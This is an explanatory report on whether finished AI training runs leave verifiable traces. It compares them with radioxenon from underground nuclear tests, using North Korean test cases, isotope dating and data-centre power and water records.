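# What evidence a finished AI training run leaves, compared with the radioactive traces of a nuclear test

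## What would count as a trace of a finished training run?

An underground nuclear explosion produces radioactive forms of xenon gas, known as radioxenon. Some of the gas can seep up through the rock, drift across borders and reach a monitoring station weeks after the test. States that did not observe the explosion can then show that it happened.

An AI training run is the computation that produces an AI model, often using thousands of chips for weeks or months. States are now considering agreements that would limit such runs, and to enforce a limit they would need to know who had broken it. A trace is anything left after an event that lets someone infer the event happened, such as radioxenon after a nuclear test. Whether a training run leaves a trace depends on what happens during the run and what remains when it stops.

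### How a training run proceeds

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. These numbers are close to random when training starts. Chips process a batch of examples, measure how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error. They then adjust all the weights slightly and move on to the next batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, describes large runs as thousands or millions of these updates, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips with very fast links between them.

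A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them into pieces, each with millions or billions of values, and places one piece on each chip. Throughout the run, every chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model.

During training, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. At the end it saves the final weights as files. Anyone who holds those files can copy them undetectably, as Shavit points out, and can run the model on much more modest hardware than training required. The chips then move on to other work, which may be training another model, answering users' requests or running a climate simulation, and the building looks the same as before.

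The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total follows from a multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of running time

Shavit uses the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that he rates at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day. Training Chinchilla, the language model named in his paper's title, took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. One H100 would need about 6,670 days to do that, 19 would need about a year, and about 220 would need a month. A projected model of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 4,000 chips for a year or 49,000 for a month. These figures assume that every chip constantly runs at its full rated speed, so a real run would need more chips or more time.

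The same total can therefore come from a small installation running for a long time or a huge one running briefly. An outsider who knows only how long a data centre was busy, or only how many chips it holds, cannot tell the size of the run. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

### Why evidence after the run matters

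A government might cap the total FLOP of a training run, or ban the sale of certain chips to certain buyers. Several states might agree to pause large runs. A developer can break any of these rules before anyone looks, and other states have few ways to watch it happen. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of one another's computing. Satellites and intelligence work can show its broad features, such as investment in chips and power supply.

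According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official alleged in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, despite US export controls. The official said the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove the technical indicators that might reveal their use. The official would not say how the government had obtained the information, so outsiders could not check the allegation.

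A further difficulty is that a trace may prove that training took place without showing that it exceeded a compute cap. Suppose the cap is H FLOP. Evidence from before the run reaches H doesn't show a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. An inspector needs evidence from after the run passes H, and is very unlikely to get any from the moment just after it does. Shavit, whose scheme has chips occasionally record part of the weights, therefore offers a guarantee only for runs that reach at least 2H.

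Evidence found after a training run also cannot undo it, and by then copies of the weights may be anywhere. The main value of such evidence is deterrence, which depends on the developer. Shavit assumes a developer that is willing to break the rule, but only if it can keep appearing compliant. A good chance of discovery soon after the run is enough to deter such a developer, and his worked example aims for a 90 percent chance within 30 days of the run's end. A developer that does not mind exposure, or that needs the model for only a few weeks, is harder to deter.

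Nuclear inspectors have worked with much longer delays. Several years after Israel bombed a building in Syria, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

### How test-ban monitoring divides the work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensor stations. CTBTO (2026) lists 307 of the 337 planned facilities as certified. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive atoms.

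The wave-recording stations detect and locate an event. CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* explains that their data can also help to distinguish a natural event from one that people may have caused. The data cannot reliably establish that an explosion was nuclear, since a large enough conventional explosion also shakes the ground. Analysts need radioactive remains to prove that, and radionuclide monitoring is the only one of the four technologies that can supply the proof. Each radioactive isotope gives off radiation at characteristic energies, which identify it, and analysts know which isotopes a nuclear explosion generates and in what proportions. CTBTO leaves the final judgement to its member states.

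After North Korea's test of 3 September 2017, the CTBTO kept the finding that an explosion had occurred separate from the finding that it was nuclear. More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis, which put the magnitude at 6.1 and the location in the area of the country's test site. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* still described the event only as consistent with a man-made explosion. Analysts could class it as nuclear once they had detected matching radioactivity in the air.

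When the signal is weak, even the first finding is in doubt. In February 2026 the United States published details of what it called a secret Chinese nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away, and that it was almost certainly an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the ratios of the seismic waves fitted an explosion. But the signal was faint and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. China denied the allegation.

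The CTBTO had said earlier that month that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. CTBTO (2026) then reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the system can identify a test. It said that these data alone could not establish the cause. The treaty provides further ways to investigate small explosions, but states can use them only once it is in force.

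An inspector who suspects an AI developer has the same two jobs: to show that a data centre did a great deal of computing during a certain period, and to show that the computing was a training run that broke a rule. Shavit sees no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing some unrelated scientific calculation. Telling permitted training from forbidden training is harder still, because both use the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data.

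### Baker's remark on environmental sampling

Baker suggests in his study that AI might lack a counterpart to nuclear residues. In an appendix comparing the two fields, he lists the efficacy of environmental sampling as one difference and writes that there are "no obvious analogues for AI".

Baker was writing about uranium enrichment. To make material for a weapon, a state can spin uranium in centrifuges until it has concentrated the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The process scatters distinctive particles, which he describes as detectable from some distance. Inspectors can collect them by wiping a surface with a cloth, which they then send to a laboratory. IAEA inspectors took environmental samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles of human origin at all three, which Iran struggled to explain.

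The xenon from a nuclear test comes from an explosion that lasts an instant, and the wind carries it to monitoring stations abroad. Uranium enrichment is more like AI training in at least one respect, because it is a long industrial process on equipment with lawful uses. Shavit makes the same comparison, noting that centrifuges of the same type can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how long they run and how they are arranged.

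Baker's remark therefore does not settle whether training has a counterpart to xenon. It is also just one item in a list, and the word "obvious" allows for traces that are harder to find. His own proposals rely on records that someone would have to set up beforehand, such as a tamper-evident log of a chip's activity.

### Six questions to ask of a trace

Uranium dust and xenon both remain after the activity that produced them, but inspectors have to collect and interpret them differently. The same will be true of a power bill, a checkpoint or an engineer's memory. We can compare these different kinds of evidence by asking the same six questions about each.

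- Is the trace unavoidable? Fission produces xenon whether the testers want it or not, although the rock may hold the gas in. CTBTO stations detected radioxenon after North Korea's 2013 test but none after the one in 2009. In AI training the final weights are unavoidable, since they are the purpose of the run, and researchers can study them for signs of how the developer made them. Checkpoints exist only because the developer saved them.

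- Does it leave the site? Xenon crosses borders without anyone's permission. A cloth swipe requires an inspector in the room, and so a legal right to enter or a government willing to open the door. Evidence that stays inside a data centre is worth little to a foreign state unless inspectors get in or someone brings it out.

- Is it specific to the event? Some civilian sources release xenon in concentrations close to those from a weapon test. After North Korea's test of January 2016, several measurements fitted either a release from the test or some other source, and CTBTO (2016) called them inconclusive. For AI, specificity comes in degrees. A trace might reveal heavy computing and nothing more, or it might identify training, a particular model, or the type of chip. Proof of the chip type could decide an export-control case and be useless for enforcing a compute cap.

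- Can an inspector date it? The relative quantities of different isotopes can indicate when an explosion took place. Under an agreed pause the date decides everything, because a run that was lawful in one week is a violation in the next. Computer files carry dates as well, but the developer's own machines write them.

- How long does it last? Radioxenon decays and disperses. Two months after the January 2016 test, CTBTO noted that the chance of detecting relevant isotopes was still shrinking. A digital record has no half-life. It may survive for decades or be gone in a second, depending on who holds it and what they want.

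- Can the developer remove it, or can anyone forge it? Nobody can call back a gas once it has escaped. A developer, by contrast, controls its own machines. Shavit accepts the general view among hardware-security specialists that unlimited physical access lets an attacker defeat a chip's protections, though he expects most such attacks to leave damage that a later inspection would reveal. Forgery could serve either side. A developer might invent an innocent history for a forbidden model, and an accuser might invent a guilty one: Baker warns that documents from a national intelligence agency could be fake, which is one reason why arms-control treaties let inspectors go and look for themselves.

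## How does radioactive xenon reveal a nuclear test weeks later?

Very little radioactive xenon reaches a distant monitoring station. At the station in Takasaki, Japan, a reading of 1 millibecquerel (mBq) per cubic metre of air would be high. That is an average of one decay every thousand seconds, which corresponds to only about 650 atoms of xenon-133 in each cubic metre. Analysts can learn something from so few atoms because they know how fission produces them, how fast they decay and which civilian plants also release them.

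### From fission to escaping gas

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium nuclei into lighter nuclei, most of them unstable. An unstable nucleus turns into the next element in the periodic table, then the next, until it reaches a stable form. Xenon lies partway along several of these decay chains, which De Geer (2012) sets out in full in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*. In the chain that leads to xenon-133, tellurium decays into iodine-133. Half of the iodine then decays into xenon in 20.8 hours, its half-life. When plutonium fissions, only about one xenon-133 atom in 800 comes directly from the split, and the rest form through the chain over the following days.

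Four forms of radioactive xenon are useful for monitoring. The number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons in the nucleus, and an m means the nucleus still has surplus energy. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2018) gives the half-lives below, and the remaining shares are calculated from them.

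| Form of xenon | Half-life | Left after 7 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | 3 parts in a million | effectively none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.20 days | 11% | 1 part in 34 million |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 40% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 66% | 4% |

These lifetimes suit test detection because the longer-lived isotopes last long enough to cross a sea, but all of them decay too quickly to build up in the atmosphere from year to year.

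The heat of an underground explosion melts the surrounding rock. *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* (De Geer, 2013) describes how the melt runs to the bottom of the cavity within seconds and begins to harden into glass there at around 1,000 °C. Most fission products condense at high temperatures, so they dissolve in the melt and stay in the glass. Xenon, a noble gas, reacts with almost nothing and doesn't condense, so it remains free in the cavity after nearly everything else has solidified.

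Some of the gas may then escape. The pressure of the explosion can drive it through cracks at once, which specialists call venting. Otherwise it may seep upwards for weeks, especially when atmospheric pressure falls and draws gas out of fissures. People can also release it by opening a tunnel or drilling into the cavity for samples. De Geer notes that such leaks were common when the major nuclear powers often tested underground. CTBTO scientists Saey, Becker and Wotawa wrote in 2007 that venting probably releases a much larger fraction of the gas than later seepage.

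### Catching the gas

Takasaki is about 1,000 kilometres from North Korea's test site at Punggye-ri. De Geer describes how its sampling machine, SAUNA, works. For 12 hours, it draws about one cubic metre of air an hour through activated charcoal, which traps the xenon. About seven hours of processing reduce the sample to roughly one cubic centimetre of xenon, nearly all of it the stable kind found in any air. A detector then measures electrons and gamma rays from the gas for about 11 hours. Radioactive xenon emits both almost simultaneously, so the system can exclude most stray radiation by looking for electrons and gamma rays that arrive together.

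The detection limit is about 0.2 mBq per cubic metre for three of the four forms. At that level, one atom decays in each cubic metre of air every 83 minutes. The limit for xenon-135 is higher, about 0.9 mBq, because much of it decays while the machine prepares the sample.

To find where the xenon came from, analysts put weather records into an atmospheric transport model, which traces imaginary particles backwards along the winds that reached the station. De Meutter and colleagues treat each square of a map in turn as the possible source. They calculate the release from that square that would best reproduce the readings at all the stations, including readings of zero, and then score the remaining mismatch. They repeat this with 51 slightly different versions of the weather, because nobody knows the winds exactly. The result is an area on the map whose size depends on the weather and on how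 many stations were downwind.

### The isotope clock

The different half-lives allow analysts to estimate when the fission took place. The share of an isotope that remains is:

share left = (1/2)^(time elapsed ÷ half-life)

After 55 days, or about 10.5 half-lives, 0.07 percent of the xenon-133 remains. The same period is only about 4.6 half-lives for xenon-131m, so 4 percent of it remains. Decay alone has therefore increased the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 about 57-fold, and the ratio doubles every 9.4 days. A tester may be able to keep the gas underground but cannot change its decay rate, so an analyst who knows the starting ratio can calculate the age of any gas that escapes from the ratio in a sample. The calculation works regardless of how much gas escaped or how far the wind diluted it, because dilution affects both isotopes equally.

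The calculation above assumes that all the xenon is present from the start, but xenon-131m forms slowly from iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days. (Only about 1 percent of the iodine's decays produce xenon-131m. The rest produce stable xenon directly.) As long as the iodine and xenon stay together underground, the iodine keeps producing xenon-131m, so the amount rises for about two weeks before it falls. At 55 days, nearly 10 percent of all the xenon-131m the iodine will ever produce is still there, compared with 4 percent in the simple calculation. Xenon-133 forms from iodine-133, which decays much faster, so including the iodine raises the xenon-133 figure only from 0.07 to about 0.08 percent.

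With the iodine included, the ratio at 55 days is about twice what the simple calculation predicts. An analyst who started from the full fission yields and left out the iodine would date the explosion about ten days too early. Analysts therefore solve equations for the whole decay chain, and they must assume when the xenon separated from the iodine.

The time at which the gas escapes also determines which isotopes a station can detect. Gas that escapes in the first hour contains almost no xenon-131m, because little of the iodine that produces it has decayed. Gas that escapes after several weeks contains plenty of xenon-131m relative to xenon-133, but the two short-lived isotopes have decayed away. Goodwin, Britton and Davies (2020), in *A Consideration of Radioxenon Detections Around the Korean Peninsula*, conclude that a station could detect all four isotopes in one sample from the North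 Korean site only within a narrow range of times and circumstances.

### The test of February 2013

North Korea carried out its third announced nuclear test on 12 February 2013. CTBTO recorded it with 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations, measured a magnitude of 4.9, and sent its member states the first data in little more than an hour. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* reports that three weeks of radioactivity data from stations in Japan and around North Korea showed no significant sign of a nuclear test. According to Tokyo Weekender, CTBTO said in mid-March that its stations were highly unlikely to pick up any radioactive traces.

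Then three samples collected at Takasaki between 7 and 9 April contained both xenon-133 and xenon-131m. Two samples collected at Ussuriysk in Russia on 12 and 13 April contained lower levels. CTBTO calculated from the isotope ratio that the fission had occurred more than 50 days before the Takasaki detection, and the test had taken place 55 days before it. JAEA also found the ratio consistent with the date of the explosion. It used the same Takasaki samples, so its finding supports CTBTO's calculation but isn't a second measurement.

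In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) concluded that the gas probably came from the February explosion and escaped seven weeks after it. The two stations had never recorded a similar combination of isotopes. A single leak could not explain all the readings. The team calculated that each release contained about 7 × 10^11 Bq of xenon-131m, equivalent to 1 to 10 percent of the total xenon from a 10-kiloton explosion. The range is wide because the share depends on when the gas escaped and how far the elements had separated underground before then.

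Nobody knows for certain how the gas escaped. The CTBTO said such gas can escape through natural seepage or human activity at the site. The estimated time of release coincided with low atmospheric pressure, which is consistent with seepage but does not rule out that someone had opened a tunnel.

The wind analysis was less definite about where the xenon came from than the isotopes were about when it was produced. De Meutter and colleagues found two possible source areas for the xenon-133, one roughly over North Korea and another near the border between China and Mongolia. They favored the border area when faint readings counted heavily and the North Korean test site, Punggye-ri, when strong readings dominated. Civilian xenon may have contaminated the faint readings, and when they set those to zero in another trial, the likely area shrank around Punggye-ri. The air samples alone would have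 left the location open to dispute. They were persuasive because seismologists had already located an explosion at Punggye-ri on a date that matched the one estimated from the isotopes.

Even so, Ringbom and colleagues could not tell whether the device had used uranium or plutonium. One reason may be that the starting ratio of the two decay chains differs between the fuels by only about 14 percent, based on the fission yields De Geer lists. Two days of decay would change the ratio by more than that. The short-lived isotopes distinguish the fuels better, but none were left by April.

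### Xenon from reactors and medical plants

When CTBTO announced the 2013 detection, its radionuclide expert Mika Nikkinen said his team was still ruling out other possible sources. A reactor or other nuclear activity could have released the same isotopes under certain conditions, although CTBTO had no information of such a release. Most civilian radioactive xenon comes from the normal operation of power reactors and plants that make medical isotopes.

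Stations therefore detect xenon routinely. In 2015 the median level of xenon-133 at the Takasaki station was 0.151 mBq per cubic metre, according to *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2017). The level rose above 1 mBq per cubic metre six times that year, and nobody could link any of those episodes to North Korea.

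Analysts can often tell a bomb from a reactor by the proportions of the xenon isotopes. A power reactor runs for months, so the amount of xenon-135, which decays quickly, becomes steady relative to xenon-133. De Geer puts the ratio of xenon-135 activity to xenon-133 activity at 0.3 to 0.5 in such a reactor, whereas a recent explosion gives a far higher value. But medical isotope plants can emit xenon in the same proportions as a nuclear explosion, as *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) points out. Many samples also contain only one detectable isotope, so analysts can't calculate a ratio.

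Goodwin and colleagues, who analyse monitoring data for the British government, describe an example of this problem. Takasaki detected xenon-133 in several consecutive samples in January and February 2018. Winds could have carried it from North Korea's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon if the reactor had released about 6.4 × 10^11 Bq at a time. The team gives this estimate as an upper limit, uncertain by at least a factor of ten, and it is more than sixty times the figure they had taken from published averages. In January 2019 the station detected xenon-133 again. The winds were consistent with a leak from either Yongbyon or the test site, although the team could assume that no test had taken place around that time.

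Stations with lower detection limits would reduce the confusion by finding a second isotope more often. A laboratory can also store a sample and measure it again after the xenon-133 has decayed and no longer hides the xenon-131m. Civilian producers can help by limiting their emissions. The Wire reports that the isotope maker NorthStar has signed a pact to do this for the benefit of the monitoring stations.

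### What the other North Korean tests released

North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, had a yield of about 0.9 kilotons by De Geer's account. CTBTO then had ten of its planned forty noble-gas stations, none nearby. Its nearest particle stations, at Takasaki, Okinawa and Sand Point in Alaska, found nothing, even when laboratories measured the filters again. The transport model predicted that xenon would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada on 22 October, with peaks on the 23rd and the 27th. The station there recorded raised levels of xenon-133 on the 21st and the 25th. The CTBTO scientists checked known xenon sources closer to the station and judged a one-kiloton explosion in Korea to be the most realistic explanation.

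De Geer (2013) also refers to three air samples that the United States collected nearer the site, off northern Honshu, about 66 hours after the explosion. They contained both xenon-133 and xenon-135, and only recent fission could have produced that much xenon-135.

North Korea's test of 25 May 2009 was about five times as powerful as its 2006 test, yet no station detected xenon from it. De Geer was not surprised. Seismic studies estimated that the explosion was about 550 metres underground, compared with 200 metres in 2006, and a study based on the position of a tunnel entrance estimated a depth of up to 800 metres. In Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon*, Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, suggested a combination of deliberate concealment and luck, since an explosion sometimes melts and collapses the rock in a way that seals the cavity. His officials called this an educated guess.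 Few scientists believed that North Korea had faked the test with conventional explosives, because it would have had to move thousands of tonnes of them unnoticed and detonate them simultaneously.

The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* anticipated how the absence of xenon could be used in the US Congress by both sides of the debate over the test-ban treaty. Opponents could claim that only radioactive material proves a nuclear explosion. Supporters could answer that suspicious seismic signals without such material are exactly what would justify an on-site inspection.

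After the test of 6 January 2016, Takasaki recorded raised xenon-133 in five consecutive samples between 16 and 19 February. De Meutter and colleagues (2017) found these readings compatible with a leak from Punggye-ri of about 7 × 10^12 Bq. They estimated that a leak of that size would require at least 1.3 percent of the xenon-133 from a 10-kiloton explosion. They considered a single civilian source unlikely, but this assumes that no such source in the region releases more than 10^12 Bq a day.

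The station found no xenon-131m this time. This is consistent with a test, because the model predicted at most 0.24 mBq per cubic metre and the detector needed 0.29. But without xenon-131m, the analysts could not use the isotopes to date the release. The same group wrote in 2018 that it could not rule out a civilian origin, and the CTBTO had also left the question open.

There is even less evidence from the second test of that year, on 9 September. Kalinowski (2017), in *IMS Radioxenon Monitoring after the Announced Nuclear Tests of the DPRK*, counts 27 xenon systems that operated for at least part of the following two months, one fewer than after the January test. In the introduction to their 2018 study, De Meutter and colleagues discuss earlier xenon findings from 2013 and January 2016 but mention none from September. This omission is weak evidence that no station made a notable detection.

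Within ten days of North Korea's nuclear test on 3 September 2017, South Korea's nuclear safety commission announced that a detector in the country's north-east had found xenon-133 nine times and mobile equipment off the east coast had found it four times. The Japan Times' *South Korea confirms traces of radioactive gas from North Korea's nuclear test* (2017) reports that the commission attributed the gas to the test but could not tell whether the device was a hydrogen bomb, as North Korea had said. The commission mentioned only xenon-133, which reactors also release, so it presumably based the attribution on winds and timing.

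Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe three particle samples that CTBTO sent to laboratories from its own station at Ussuriysk, and a few raised xenon readings there in mid-October, about six weeks after the explosion. Raised readings at that station do not necessarily come from a test, for the reasons Goodwin and colleagues give. The 2013 detection remains the best documented of those made weeks after a test, because it is the only one in which two isotopes appeared together and agreed with a known date.

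### A possible test in May 2010

In a 2012 paper, De Geer argued that measurements from four monitoring stations in May 2010 also revealed a small, unannounced nuclear test. On 13 May, a South Korean station at Geojin, near the border, recorded 2.45 mBq per cubic metre of xenon-133 and about 10 mBq of xenon-135. Xenon-135 has a half-life of nine hours, so this much of it meant that the fission was recent. Two days later, Takasaki began to detect xenon-133, and Okinawa began to detect barium-140 and lanthanum-140, which it did for a week. Ussuriysk also detected lanthanum-140, at about a tenth of Okinawa's level.

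Central to De Geer's case is the barium, a solid that should have stayed underground. But barium-140 descends from xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds. If the gas escapes within seconds, it turns into barium in the open air and sticks to dust, which the wind can carry to a filter. A leaking reactor would not release its gas so fast, and an accident violent enough to do so would also have scattered other fission products, which the stations did not find. De Geer therefore inferred an explosion. Barium-140 decays into lanthanum, so comparing the amounts of the two can date an explosion for the first week or so. He used this method to date the explosion to 10 or 11 May.

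No seismic station had reported an explosion on those days. De Geer accepted an estimate that a blast of up to 50 tonnes of TNT in solid rock could go undetected abroad. His own data also posed a problem, because the xenon suggested a slightly later date than the barium, and Geojin had found no xenon-133m. He could reconcile the measurements only by supposing that an earlier test, in April, had left old xenon in the same cavity. He found support in a North Korean newspaper, which claimed on 12 May that there had been a success in nuclear fusion on 15 April.

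His 2013 paper no longer proposes an April test and explains the dates by the chemistry of the cavity. The decay chains that lead to xenon-133 and xenon-135 both pass through tellurium. The xenon-135 chain leaves the tellurium stage within about a minute, while the xenon-133 chain takes a few hours. If the molten rock hardens within half an hour, it traps tellurium that would have become xenon-133 but very little that would have become xenon-135. The remaining gas then looks younger than it is. Correcting for this moves the xenon date back by 6 to 30 hours, enough to agree with the barium date.

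De Geer also reported that laboratory data from two of the Okinawa samples showed cerium-141, which descends from a form of xenon with a half-life of only 1.73 seconds. He regards this as unambiguous proof of a nuclear explosion. The measurements are faint, one about twice as large as its uncertainty and the other about three times. In 2012 he had explained the apparent absence of cerium by saying that its parent gas decayed too quickly to escape. The two positions are compatible if a trace escaped in the first ten seconds, as he now calculates, but this means his theory could easily explain either the presence or the absence of cerium.

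Other researchers tested parts of the argument, and De Geer summarises their work:

- Wotawa (2012) found that releases from North Korea could reproduce the pattern at the four stations, with an immediate leak followed by another one to one and a half days later.
- Wright (2013) looked for a reactor or other nuclear plant in the region that could have been responsible and did not find one.
- A Finnish group, Ihantola and colleagues (2013), dated the barium and lanthanum to the afternoon of 12 May. De Geer recalculated their result with different statistics and arrived at 11 May, with an uncertainty of about two days.
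- Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched the records of a seismic station in China, 380 kilometres from the test site. They ruled out any explosion in firm contact with the rock above about one tonne of TNT near the site, or slightly more elsewhere in the country.

The seismic result is the most serious difficulty, because De Geer's figures for the escaped gas require an explosion of at least one to ten tonnes. The seismic result and his figures can both be right only if the device exploded in a large cavity, where air absorbs much of the shock before it reaches the rock. He calculates that a cavity of 300 to 1,200 cubic metres would be enough for a test of 10 to 40 tonnes, and cites an American tunnel test of 1985 in which a 21-tonne explosion produced the seismic signal expected from less than half a tonne. Such a cavity is feasible, but there is no direct evidence that North Korea dug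 one.

He thinks two further explanations are very unlikely. The explosion might have occurred just across the border in China or Russia, or someone might have released the isotopes deliberately to test or provoke the monitoring system. Such a hoax would need little material, but the right mixtures would have to reach the right stations at the right times.

According to De Geer, US and CTBTO representatives refused to comment on his first paper. The radioactive evidence points to recent fission, but by the time of his second paper nobody had found a matching explosion for May 2010. In 2013, by contrast, analysts could match their xenon to an explosion that seismologists had already timed and located.

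### What remains at the test site

An inspector at the test site could find far more radioactive gas. De Geer estimates that after the 2009 test, air at the ground surface could have contained several thousand becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre two weeks later, and still several thousandths of a becquerel after four months. Inspectors could also look for argon-37, another noble gas, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. Its half-life is 35 days, so about a third of it remains after 55 days. *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* (2010) predicts that argon-37 will give a stronger signal than xenon from about the fiftieth day. Measurements of gas from a well near the cavity of Gasbuggy, a 27-kiloton American test, confirmed that prediction.

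The solid debris stays radioactive much longer than the xenon. Caesium-137, one of the fission products, has a half-life of 30 years. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what inspectors might learn from the debris of very small tests, with yields from one gram to 100 kilograms of TNT. States usually carry out these tests underground in a steel vessel strong enough to contain the blast. The debris inside consists of fission products and unused plutonium, and some of its gamma rays pass through the vessel wall.

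A larger yield leaves more fission products for the same amount of plutonium, so an inspector can estimate the yield by comparing the gamma rays from the fission products with those from the plutonium. The comparison also depends on factors the inspector may not know, such as the thickness of the shielding, the mass of plutonium and the time since the test. The researchers therefore simulated 66 million combinations of test and measurement and trained a machine-learning model on 82 ratios from each. For measurements between one month and one year after the test, the estimated yield was off by 12.4 percent on average. The model correctly classified tests as over or within a one-kilogram limit more than 95 percent of the time, even for yields within 100 grams of the limit.

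All of these results come from simulations that assume the debris coats the inside of the vessel evenly. The study doesn't test the method beyond a year, although much of the debris would still be radioactive then. The United States and most other nuclear-armed states read the treaty as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and neither the yield nor the gamma rays directly show whether one occurred. The method also requires the state's cooperation, since the simulated detector stands 20 centimetres from the vessel.

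## What escapes from the data centre, and does any record of it last?

Almost all the electricity that a data centre's chips consume leaves the building as heat, whatever they are calculating. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which creates new atoms, the calculation produces no new substance that could drift away and reveal what was calculated.

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) for a 90-day training run:

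100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 216,000 megawatt-hours, or 216 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates one gigawatt with the demand of about a million US homes. On that basis, the run would use as much electricity as 100,000 homes over the same 90 days. The cooling system releases the resulting heat into the outside air, where the wind disperses it. Soon after the chips stop, the buildings cool and no heat is left to measure. Unlike radioxenon, heat doesn't indicate what produced it, since a steelworks that used the same energy would warm the air in the same way.

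Some data centres also release matter, as water vapour from cooling towers or exhaust from their own gas turbines. Its composition depends on the cooling system and the fuel, so it carries no information about the computation. The energy they release is evidence of a past run only if someone measured it at the time and kept the measurement.

### Who holds the measurements

Practice differs between companies and countries, but the usual arrangements are roughly these:

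| Record | Usual holder | Time between readings | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter data | Power utility | Often 15 minutes to an hour | Depends on the utility's rules and local law |
| Fast grid recordings | Grid operator | A fraction of a second | Depends on the operator, which may save only notable events because the files are large |
| Water meter data | Water utility | Often a month, for billing | Depends on the utility's rules and local law |
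| Satellite images | Space agencies and image companies | Days to months | Often years, in archives that outsiders can search |

The utilities and the grid operator usually work in the developer's own country, so a foreign inspector needs their cooperation or their government's. Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission.

### Electricity and water meters

Meter data could show when a site became busy, when it went quiet and how much energy it used in between. The energy used limits how much computing the site could have done. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a data centre in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and estimates that it has the equivalent of 276,000 H100 chips in 340 MW of computing equipment, or about 810 chips per megawatt. If all of the 100 MW in the example went to equipment like this, and every chip ran at the full speed that Shavit assumes for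 the H100, the site could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, some 1,100 times what Chinchilla needed.

The ceiling depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists a Huawei site in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in 170 MW, and at that efficiency the ceiling falls to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Figures for a newer Memphis site in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* would raise it to 9.1 × 10^26. An inspector who knew the energy exactly but not the chips would therefore be unsure of the ceiling by a factor of about 2.5. The true total could be much lower, since chips rarely run at full speed and may have spent part of the time on other work, so a ceiling is more useful for clearing a developer than for proving a violation. If an agreement capped runs at 10^27 FLOP, the meter would show that this site could not have broken the cap by itself in 90 days.

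Water records are weaker evidence of the same kind. Evaporating a litre of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so a site that shed all 216 GWh by evaporation would use about 320 million litres. That would stand out on a utility's bills. But air-cooled sites need little water, and sites that cool by evaporation use more in hot weather even if the computing stays the same. Monthly readings also leave the start and end of a run uncertain by weeks.

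### Swings in power demand

Fast grid recordings could reveal more than the total, because training makes demand rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) explains that thousands of chips go through the same steps together. They draw high power while they calculate, then much less while they exchange results or wait for a checkpoint to finish. Demand can swing by tens of megawatts in cycles of one to 20 seconds. Answering users' requests involves fewer synchronised machines, so the swings are smaller.

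*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which argues for designing data centres and power grids together, describes even more abrupt changes. Demand can move by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when the chips start a job, enter or leave a checkpoint, or recover from a fault. A complete recording of demand might therefore show when a run began and when it was interrupted.

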